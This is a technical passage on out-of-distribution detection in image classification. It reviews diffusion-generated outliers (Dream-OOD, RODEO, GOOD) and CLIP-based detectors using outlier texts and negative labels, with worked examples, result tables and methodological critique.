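The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as the step $t$ goes from 0 to $T$, so the picture gradually disappears. A network learns to predict the noise from $x_t$, and rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the clean picture. For a pixel with value 0.8, $\bar\alpha_t=0.25$ and noise of −0.4, the noisy value is 0.05. If the network predicts noise of −0.3, the estimated clean value is 0.63. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

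Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also take a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents a caption, and use it to steer the denoising. A developer can therefore generate outliers by changing the embedding, the starting picture or the denoising steps.

### Dream-OOD: changing the embedding

Stable Diffusion can draw almost anything that has a name, but it is hard to list in words everything that lies just outside a class. Dream-OOD, the method of Du and colleagues, looks for these outliers among embeddings instead of words:

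1. Take the text embedding of each class name from Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which stays fixed.
2. Train an image encoder to place each ID image near the embedding of its class name.
3. Find ID images at the edge of the data, where the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image is large.
4. Draw several new points around each of these images from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and keep the point that is farthest from its $k$-th nearest training image.
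5. Give that point to Stable Diffusion in place of the class name's embedding.
6. Train the classifier to separate the resulting pictures from ID images by their energy score, as in VOS.

Suppose the embeddings lie on a circle, with the cats between 0° and 20° and the dogs around 90°. Starting from the cat at 20°, the method draws points at 12°, 35° and 88°. It keeps the point at 35° because the other two have close neighbours among the cats or dogs. The method measures distance to embeddings from every class, which reduces the risk that an outlier sampled for one class falls inside another.

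The variance controls how difficult the outliers are. Larger values gave pictures that looked less like the original class. On ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, a variance of 0.03 worked best, and 0.2 produced far outliers that didn't help the classifier learn a tight boundary.

Too small a variance would contaminate the outliers with ID images. Du and colleagues show this indirectly with a variant that generates extra ID examples by starting from images in the middle of a class and using a small variance. Training on these as ordinary examples raised accuracy from 87.3% to 88.5%. The same generator can supply outliers or ID examples, depending on where sampling starts and how large the variance is.

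The researchers also tried simpler ways of choosing embeddings, with the same number of pictures each time. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Source of the embedding | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Class name with random noise added | 89.9 | 88.8 |
| Class name with learned noise added | 91.5 | 87.7 |
| Mixture of two class names | 90.8 | 87.1 |
| Names of other classes | 87.8 | 85.9 |
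| Dream-OOD | 92.0 | 90.2 |

Asking the generator for other classes by name worked worst, although the ImageNet-100 version could use the names of 900 other ImageNet classes. Its AUROC was below the 90.0% of an ordinary classifier scored by maximum softmax probability. Mixing two class names tended to produce images that still showed a known class, unlike the pixel blends described earlier. Random noise produced either ID images or images far from the class.

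### RODEO: changing the starting picture

A text-to-image model has its own habits of style, which can make its pictures easy to tell from the training data. RODEO, from Mirzaei and colleagues, keeps more of the original style by starting from an ID image:

1. Collect the 1,000 words closest to the class name in Word2Vec, a model that places words with similar uses near one another. For "screw", one such word is "nail".
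2. Remove words that are too similar to the class name, and sample from the rest, favouring the closer ones.
3. Add descriptions of damage, such as "a photo of a broken screw", from a fixed list of 14 templates.
4. Add noise to an ID image up to a random depth between 0.3 and 0.6 of the full diffusion process.
5. Remove the noise step by step, using CLIP to guide the picture towards the new description. CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a text.
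6. Discard the result if CLIP finds that it still matches the original class name too well.

The depth in the fourth step sets how much of the original image remains. In one common noise schedule, the original's weight $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is the cosine of an angle that grows from 0° to 90°, so it is 0.89 at a depth of 0.3 and 0.59 at 0.6. Drawing the depth at random gives outliers of varying difficulty. The paper's appendix gives a range of 0 to 0.6 instead, which would include images that hardly change and that the final filter would have to remove.

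Taken literally, the two filters are very strict. The word filter removes any word closer to the class name than ImageNet class names are to each other on average. "Nail" is probably closer to "screw" than that, so the rule might remove the paper's own example. The image filter removes any image that matches the class name better than ImageNet photographs match wrong labels on average. A picture of a broken screw should match "screw" much better than that, yet the published examples include damaged objects, so the researchers may have applied the filter more loosely than the formula implies. A strict filter protects against contamination but also removes the nearest outliers.

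RODEO depends on meaningful class names. Mirzaei and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a hospital knows, for example, that its images are healthy CT scans. A factory that identifies its parts only by serial number would have to describe them before using RODEO.

### GOOD: changing the denoising steps

Neither method asks the trained classifier which pictures it finds difficult. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, also object that a small change to an embedding can have a large and unpredictable effect on the picture. Their method uses the classifier to steer the generator directly:

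1. Start from random noise with a caption such as "a high-quality image of a hen", so that the picture begins near a known class.
2. At each denoising step, estimate the clean picture.
3. Compute how unusual the estimate looks to the classifier. For some pictures the measure is the energy score, and for others it is the distance to the $k$-th nearest ID image in feature space.
4. Nudge the picture in the direction that makes it more unusual, and continue denoising.

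The derivative of the energy score with respect to a logit is minus that class's probability. If the classifier gives a picture logits of 4, 1 and 0, the derivative is −0.94 for the first class and at most 0.05 in magnitude for the others. Raising the energy therefore mostly means weakening the evidence for the predicted class. In pictures of hens, the changes often affected the comb, feathers and claws.

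The size of the nudge sets the difficulty. Small steps give pictures that look almost like ID images, while large steps visibly change the style and subject. Gao and colleagues combine pictures made with 25 pairs of step sizes (five values for each of the two parts of the nudge) instead of looking for one best value. This spreads the outliers over a range of difficulties, much as RODEO's random depth does.

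It is unclear whether some of these outliers fall outside the known classes, since a hen with a distorted comb may still be a hen. The method also aims to change style, and training a classifier to reject hens in an unfamiliar style could make it less tolerant of covariate shift. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell only from 87.6% to 87.2%, but those images wouldn't reveal that harm.

The table gives results on ImageNet-100 in per cent, averaged over test sets of plants, textures and two kinds of scenes. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted as ID.

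| Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, energy score | 48.7 | 89.5 | 87.6 |
| VOS (feature outliers) | 49.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| NPOS (feature outliers) | 44.0 | 89.0 | 85.4 |
| Dream-OOD | 38.8 | 92.0 | 87.5 |
| GOOD, energy score | 30.8 | 92.8 | 87.2 |
| GOOD, combined score | 17.7 | 96.3 | 87.2 |

The last row makes GOOD's pictures look better than they are. It uses a new detection score that combines energy with the nearest-neighbour distance $D$:

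$$G=w\,D+(1-w)\,\hat E,\qquad w=1-e^{-a\,\text{KL}(q_{\text{test}}\,\Vert\,q_{\text{ID}})}$$

$\hat E$ is the energy rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $a$ is a positive constant. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the distribution of distances in the whole test set with that of held-out ID images, so the weight $w$ depends on the test outliers as a group. A deployed detector that receives one input at a time has no such group. If only one input in a thousand is an outlier, the two distributions will be nearly identical, and $w$ will stay close to zero.

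The row with the ordinary energy score is a fairer measure of the generated pictures' effect, which was to lower FPR95 by 17.9 points compared with no outliers. The new score accounts for the other 13.1 points. FPR95 was 32.2% with energy guidance alone and 32.9% with nearest-neighbour guidance alone, so combining pictures from both methods added little.

### Generated outliers against real ones

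Du and colleagues compared their 100,000 generated pictures with 300,000 real outliers on CIFAR-100. The generated pictures gave a lower FPR95 (40.3% versus 54.3%), but the real ones gave a higher AUROC (91.3% versus 90.2%). The better set therefore depends on whether the developer cares about one strict threshold or the ranking as a whole.

Dream-OOD's results also vary widely between test sets. It accepted only 1.1% of the outliers from iSUN but 70.9% of those from Places365. Leaving out iSUN raises its average FPR95 to 50.1%, worse than the 45.4% of NPOS on the same four sets. GOOD shows the same contrast on CIFAR-100, with 0.07% for iSUN and 54.9% for Places365. Both sets show scenes, so subject matter can't easily explain the difference. The generator's output has to be shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, so the generated pictures may share traces of resizing with the iSUN pictures. The classifier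 could then have learned to detect those traces instead of content.

RODEO had its clearest advantage over real photographs on medical scans, as in the seven-source comparison described earlier. On another set of brain-tumour scans, it reached an AUROC of 89.0%, compared with 71.8% for ImageNet photographs and 45.8% for pictures that Stable Diffusion made from text prompts. RODEO showed little advantage on everyday photographs. With single CIFAR-100 classes as the normal data, RODEO and ImageNet photographs both scored 79.6%, and ImageNet did slightly better under attack.

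Mirzaei and colleagues also tested classifiers trained on all of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which is closer to ordinary Outlier Exposure. On unaltered images from nine outlier sets, RODEO averaged 93.2% on CIFAR-10 and 88.1% on CIFAR-100. ATD, which takes its outliers from Tiny ImageNet, averaged 94.3% and 87.7%. Under attack, the two were nearly equal on CIFAR-10, but RODEO led by about ten points on CIFAR-100. The two methods also differ in ways other than their outliers, and one of the nine test sets was Tiny ImageNet.

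These RODEO results all come from adversarial training. With ordinary training, RODEO's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 83.0%. In the *BootOOD* experiments, OE with real outliers averaged 94.1% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The two sets of experiments used different networks and scores, but the 11-point gap gives no reason to expect RODEO's generated images to replace real photographs as outliers for everyday classes.

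The main experiments on GOOD compare it only with other artificial outliers, so its large lead over Dream-OOD can't settle the question.

### Has the cost gone or moved?

Image generators remove the need to search for suitable outliers, and the computing time is manageable. RODEO makes about 10,000 small pictures or 1,000 large ones in an hour on consumer graphics cards (RTX 3090), so 50,000 pictures would take about five hours if small and more than two days if large. GOOD needs only 23,000 pictures, compared with 100,000 for Dream-OOD, but each step requires extra calculations to find the nudge. For CIFAR-100, FPR95 was 19.5% with a generator of 128 × 128 pictures and 25.7% with a 512 × 512 one, which required about ten times as much computation.

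Checking all 100,000 of Dream-OOD's images at one per second would take 28 hours, but a random sample is enough to estimate contamination.

Images with several objects need more care. SynOE-OD (March 2026) makes outliers for object detectors by painting them into street scenes. This sometimes altered ID objects too, so the researchers had to repair the annotations. A quarter of the painted outliers gave most of the improvement, so a developer could generate a small batch and check it properly before generating more.

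The biggest drawback of using an image generator is the data that must be collected to train it. Stable Diffusion was trained on five billion pairs of images and captions, more than 60 times the size of 80 Million Tiny Images, and RODEO's generator was trained on 67 million images. Stable Diffusion's data, like 80 Million Tiny Images, was collected automatically from the web. The concerns about consent and offensive content that led to the withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images therefore also apply to the generator's data, even if the developer never downloads it.

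Using a generator shifts the work from collecting outliers to training the generator, but many developers can share one generator, whereas a surrogate set cleaned for one classifier may be useless for another. This saves the most work for everyday objects, which are also the easiest outliers to collect. Generators are less dependable for other kinds of images. When Mirzaei and colleagues tried DreamBooth, a method for adapting text-to-image models to particular subjects, it did well on natural images and faces but poorly on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. They attribute the poor results to the web photographs in its training data.

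Dream-OOD, RODEO and GOOD generate their images before the final training, so they also lack an advantage of the selection methods described earlier, which rescore their candidates as the network learns. A developer could gain this advantage by generating a large pool and selecting from it throughout training, but many of the images would never be used.

### Does the generator already know the test outliers?

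When researchers use a generator that someone else has trained, they can't remove test pictures from its training data, as they could from a surrogate set. The ImageNet-100 tests use plants, scenes and textures from public collections. A training set of five billion web images almost certainly includes similar pictures, and perhaps some of the same ones.

Dream-OOD and GOOD start from the known classes, without copying the test set or receiving the names of its classes. But their generators were pretrained on photographs of many other things, so the outliers they produce may lie closer to the test outliers than anything that the ID data alone could produce. The surrogate–test gap is then smaller than it would be for an input unlike the pretraining data, such as a picture from a new kind of medical scanner.

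Results on textures suggest that performance may worsen on images the generator has trouble producing. On ImageNet-100, Dream-OOD accepted 54.0% of textures as ID, while NPOS, which works in feature space, accepted only 9.0%. Gao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to Stable Diffusion's training distribution, which makes it hard to generate pictures with texture-like features. They list this dependence on pretraining as a limitation of their own method and expect broader generators to reduce it.

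Two experiments would help to separate the benefit of generating outliers from the benefit of the data the generator was trained on. One would train the same classifier twice, once with generated outliers and once with an equal number of real images from the generator's training set. If the real images worked just as well, generation would have added only a convenient way to get them. The other would test the classifier on outliers from a source that can't have been in the generator's training data, such as images from a new instrument or photographs taken after the generator was trained.

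## Do pretrained image and text models remove the need to collect outliers?

A detector can also use a pretrained model's knowledge directly, without generating images. CLIP, which RODEO uses to guide its image generator, was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. If CLIP can already match images of most things to their names, a developer may be able to describe outliers in words instead of collecting images of them.

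### Comparing an image with two phrases

CLIP has one network for images and another for text, and both produce embeddings with the same number of dimensions. Training moves each image's embedding closer to its own caption's embedding and further from the embeddings of other captions. The cosine similarity between an image embedding and a text embedding, which depends only on their directions, then measures how well the image and text match.

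Liznerski and colleagues turned this into an anomaly detector that needs no further training, an approach called zero-shot detection. If airliners are the normal class, the detector compares an image $x$ with two texts: $t_1$, "a photo of a airliner", and $t_2$, "a photo of something". Its anomaly score is

$$s(x)=\frac{e^{100\cos(x,t_2)}}{e^{100\cos(x,t_1)}+e^{100\cos(x,t_2)}}$$

A picture of an airliner with a similarity of 0.30 to the first text and 0.24 to the second would score 0.002. A picture of a dog with similarities of 0.18 and 0.22 would score 0.98. The factor of 100 turns these small differences in similarity into scores close to 0 or 1.

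The researchers also fine-tuned CLIP to lower this score for normal images and raise it for surrogate outliers. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with one class at a time treated as normal. The last column shows results for the binary classifier they trained from scratch with outliers.

| Dataset | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, fine-tuned with outliers | From scratch with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 96.1 |
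| ImageNet-30 | 99.88 | 99.90 | 97.7 |
| Birds | 97.1 | 97.5 | 84.1 |
| Textures | 90.2 | 94.6 | 73.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.0 | 94.7 | 86.4 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 96.0 | 98.4 |

Zero-shot CLIP left little room for outliers to improve results on the first three datasets. Fine-tuning helped more with textures and clothing, and far more with handwritten digits, where zero-shot CLIP was only slightly better than chance.

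The gains don't come from outliers alone, because fine-tuning also used normal images, which zero-shot CLIP never received. On MNIST, an older detector trained from scratch on normal digits without outliers scored 97.6%, more than fine-tuned CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP may have lacked training on digits. PANDA, a detector that starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, provides better evidence that outliers help. On CIFAR-10 it scored 96.2% after training on normal images alone and 98.9% when outliers were added.

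### Texts as training outliers

CLIP embeds images and texts in the same space, so a text can replace an outlier image in Outlier Exposure. *On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection* (Park, Mok and colleagues, 2023) keeps CLIP fixed and trains a linear classifier on its embeddings. The classifier learns the known classes from images and learns to make uniform predictions on outlier texts. CLIP's text embeddings tend to lie apart from its image embeddings, so the classifier might reduce the outlier loss just by distinguishing texts from images. To narrow this gap, the method adds random noise to the text embeddings.

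A first experiment used either the pictures or the class names from four image collections as outliers. The ID data were 20 ImageNet classes, and the test outliers came from ten similar ones. The table gives the percentage of test outliers accepted as ID (FPR95).

| Source | Pictures | Class names |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 29.8 | 19.6 |
| Places | 13.6 | 15.4 |
| SUN (scenes) | 18.6 | 15.0 |
| iNaturalist | 36.2 | 13.4 |
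| Mean | 24.6 | 16.1 |

Without outliers, FPR95 was 21.5%, so the pictures made detection worse on average, while 47 to 110 class names from each source improved it. Results also varied less between sources with names. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because training lasted 300 epochs with names and 25 with pictures to make up for the difference in the number of outliers.

Park and colleagues then produced outlier texts from the ID data in three ways:

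- Words: a text decoder suggests words for ID images. The method skips the 30 closest matches, keeps roughly the next 25 and removes class names.
- Descriptions: the language model GPT-3 describes what each known class looks like, and the method removes the class name.
- Captions: an image-captioning model describes ID images, and a filter is meant to remove captions that match the ID data too closely.

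These texts should lie near the known classes, but they can come very close to contamination. For example, a description of a Siamese cat as having light fur and dark points is true of every Siamese cat, yet the method treats it as an outlier because CLIP retrieves noticeably different pictures for it. Accuracy on ImageNet still rose, from 72.4% without outliers to between 76.0% and 77.5% with the three kinds of text.

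Captions worked best on ImageNet, with an AUROC of 85.9%, compared with 78.9% for OE with real pictures. But the OE result came from a different type of network, without CLIP's pretraining. The same CLIP-based classifier scored only 51.7% without outliers, so the texts clearly helped it. Even with them, it did worse than MCM, a zero-shot method that uses CLIP to compare an image with the known class names and takes the largest softmax probability. MCM scores about 90.8% on the same four test sets with the same version of CLIP.

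### Names proposed by a language model

MCM compares an image only with the known classes. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adds the names of possible outliers to this comparison. Unlike OE, it does no training with these surrogate outliers and uses them only when the detector scores an image.

A language model (GPT-3.5) generates the names, with a prompt that depends on the expected outliers. For far outliers, it groups the known classes into broad categories and lists things that look like those categories but are unrelated to them. For near outliers, it lists three lookalikes for each class. For fine-grained classes, such as bird species, it lists other species missing from the training data. In one experiment, the researchers also removed any name more than 85% similar to a known class name.

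The detector uses a softmax to turn the image's similarities to all the names into probabilities. Its score is the largest probability for a known class minus a quarter of the largest probability for an outlier name. If these two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.4. A low score marks the image as an outlier.

The proposed names don't have to describe the actual outliers. For one set of ImageNet classes, the language model proposed "submarine", and the detector matched pictures of steam locomotives with that name instead of with a known class. Asking for names of things that look unlike the known classes, or for arbitrary names, gave worse results. This agrees with the evidence that near outliers are usually more informative than distant ones.

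The table gives AUROC in per cent. In the fine-grained tests, half the classes in a dataset are known and the other half are outliers. The "largest logit" method uses the highest similarity to a known class name, without a softmax. The last column uses the real names of the test outliers, which a developer wouldn't have.

| Test | MCM | Largest logit | Proposed names | Real names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
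| Similar ImageNet classes | 98.3 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Birds | 67.5 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 81.4 |
| Cars | 68.7 | 74.8 | 71.6 | 83.7 |
| Food | 91.8 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 97.8 |
| Pets | 84.9 | 88.5 | 90.3 | 95.6 |
| Fine-grained mean | 78.2 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 89.6 |

The proposed outlier names improved on MCM in every row, but on the fine-grained tests the largest logit did as well on average without any outlier names. With all of ImageNet as the ID data, the largest logit did much worse than MCM (83.6% against 90.8%), and the proposed names did best at 93.0%.

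Even with the real names, CLIP accepted 40% of the fine-grained outliers as ID. Better guesses by the language model can't fix these errors, which come from CLIP's difficulty in telling similar species and car models apart. The bird results also depend heavily on the number of known species. Liznerski and colleagues reached 97.1% with one known species at a time, but with 100, an unfamiliar bird is accepted if it resembles any of them.

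### Thousands of words from a dictionary

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, use a dictionary instead of a language model. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet and keeps as negative labels the 10,000 that lie farthest from the known class names in CLIP's text space. A word's distance is the 5th percentile of its distances to all the class names, so a word close to several known classes ranks low even if it is far from the rest.

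With $K$ known class names $y_i$ and $M$ negative labels $\tilde y_j$, the score is

$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{\cos(x,y_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{\cos(x,y_i)/\tau}+\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{\cos(x,\tilde y_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\tau=0.01$. A high score means that the image matches the known classes as a group. Confusing two known classes with each other therefore does little harm, which may explain why NegLabel copes well with covariate shift. With sketches of the ImageNet classes as the ID data, its AUROC was 93.6%, compared with 82.3% for MCM.

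Using many negative labels raises the chance that one of them matches an ID image by accident. Suppose a cat photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.34 to one negative label, and its other similarities are negligible. The score falls to 0.02. NegLabel reduces this problem by dividing the negative labels into 100 groups and averaging the groups' scores. Only one group's score falls, so the average stays at about 0.99.

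The researchers varied the number of words and compared the farthest words with random ones. The table gives AUROC in per cent on ImageNet, where MCM scores 90.8% without negative labels.

| Number of words | Farthest words | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53.2 | 90.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| 10,000 | 94.2 | 92.0 |
| 50,000 | 92.7 | 92.2 |

The 100 farthest words were almost useless because they are far from both the known classes and the test outliers. Extending the list to 10,000 adds words that match some outliers, but going further adds words close enough to the known classes to match ID images too.

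Jiang, Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why more negative labels should help. Suppose each label matches an ID image with probability 0.05 and an outlier with probability 0.10, independently of the other labels, and the detector counts the matches. Its AUROC would be about 91% with 100 labels and above 99.99% with 1,000. Real labels aren't independent, because many overlap in meaning. The researchers also acknowledge that adding labels eventually narrows the difference between the two probabilities.

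NegLabel's preference for distant words seems to contradict the other two methods' preference for near ones. The difference probably comes from how they choose words. A language model can name a different species on request, but a similarity score doesn't show whether a word close to "daisy" names another flower or a kind of daisy. Choosing distant words is a crude way to avoid picking a kind of daisy.

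Choosing words to serve as negative labels takes a few minutes on one graphics card, and using them adds about a millisecond per image. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (2024) condenses a large set of outlier names into a small set of prototypes and generates additional hard prototypes.

### Cleaning a list of words

Selecting negative labels by their distance from the known classes still lets in some unsuitable words, as *NegRefine* (Ansari, Wang and Xiong, 2025) shows. The negative labels for ImageNet included "blue-eyed african daisy", although "daisy" is a known class. CLIP tends to score the more specific name higher, so the detector rejected a picture of a daisy. It also rejected a picture of a beach because "costa rica" matched it better than "beach". Such words contaminate the negative labels and harm detection even though the detector isn't trained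 on them.

NegRefine removes negative labels that a language model identifies as proper nouns or as subcategories of one of the ten known classes most similar to the label. It also handles pictures that show both a known class and something else. For example, a photograph of a bee on a flower has a similarity of 0.302 to "bee" and 0.319 to the negative label "tickseed sunflower", but 0.344 to the combined text "bee and tickseed sunflower". Because adding "bee" improves the match, NegRefine raises the picture's ID score.

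The test sets need cleaning as well. Ansari and colleagues cite a manual check that found that 59.5% of the sampled Places images and 25.6% of the textures belonged to ImageNet classes. A detector that accepts such an image is right, but the benchmark counts it as an error. On NINCO, a cleaner test set for ImageNet, MCM scored 74.3%, NegLabel 77.3% and NegRefine 81.9%, though NegRefine still accepted 62.0% of the outliers.

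*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that existing selection rules miss relations between words and handle difficult false negatives poorly, and it proposes a correction for the resulting bias.

*NegAS* (2026) applies negative labels to object detection. A language model generates candidate labels, and the method keeps those with the lowest minimum similarity to the known classes. Taken literally, this rule risks keeping words that closely resemble a known class. If the classes are cat and truck, "kitten" might have a similarity of 0.9 to cat and 0.5 to truck, while "umbrella" might have 0.6 to both. The rule would choose "kitten" first because it uses only each word's similarity to the class it resembles least.

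### Specialised images

Most of these experiments use photographs of everyday objects, animals and scenes, so they provide little evidence about how the methods would work in hospitals or factories. Cao and colleagues warn that a language model may not propose suitable outliers for classes that require extreme expertise or that it has never encountered. They suggest first asking the model whether it understands the classes and, if it doesn't, either describing their visual features or using MCM instead.

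Industrial defects raise a different problem because a scratched screw still fits the description "a photograph of a screw". A developer could add phrases for damage, but would have to know which kinds to expect and whether CLIP can detect them. Pretrained image networks can be used without text. The specialised method that scored about 99% on MVTec-AD compares images through pretrained features, which suggests that surrogate outliers aren't always necessary even for subtle defects. But Liznerski and colleagues point out that some developers can't use a large pretrained model, for example because of limited hardware or security concerns.

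### Has the model already seen the test outliers?

As with image generators, the pretraining data may already cover the test outliers. Liznerski and colleagues raise this objection to their own experiments. They reply that CLIP's developers studied the overlap between its training data and various benchmarks, and found only an insignificant average drop in performance after removing the overlapping data.

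This reply addresses the concern about copied images better than the concern about familiar subjects. Even if CLIP had never seen the exact test photographs, it would still have learned from many other pictures of dogs and airliners with captions that name them. That helps a developer who expects ordinary web-like pictures, but it gives less assurance about inputs that few people photograph and describe online.

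Dictionary words can narrow the gap between surrogate and test outliers in the same way. NegLabel accepted only 1.9% of the iNaturalist outliers, which are plants, as in-distribution, but 35.6% of those from Places and 43.6% of the textures. The negative labels shown in *NegRefine* include several plant names, so the word list may cover plants unusually well.

Pretraining doesn't reliably protect a detector against deliberate attacks. Mirzaei and colleagues count Liznerski and colleagues' method among recent ones that often perform significantly worse when an attacker alters the images. RODEO outscored existing detectors by up to 50% in AUROC under attack, but it needs outlier images because it trains on attacked versions of them.
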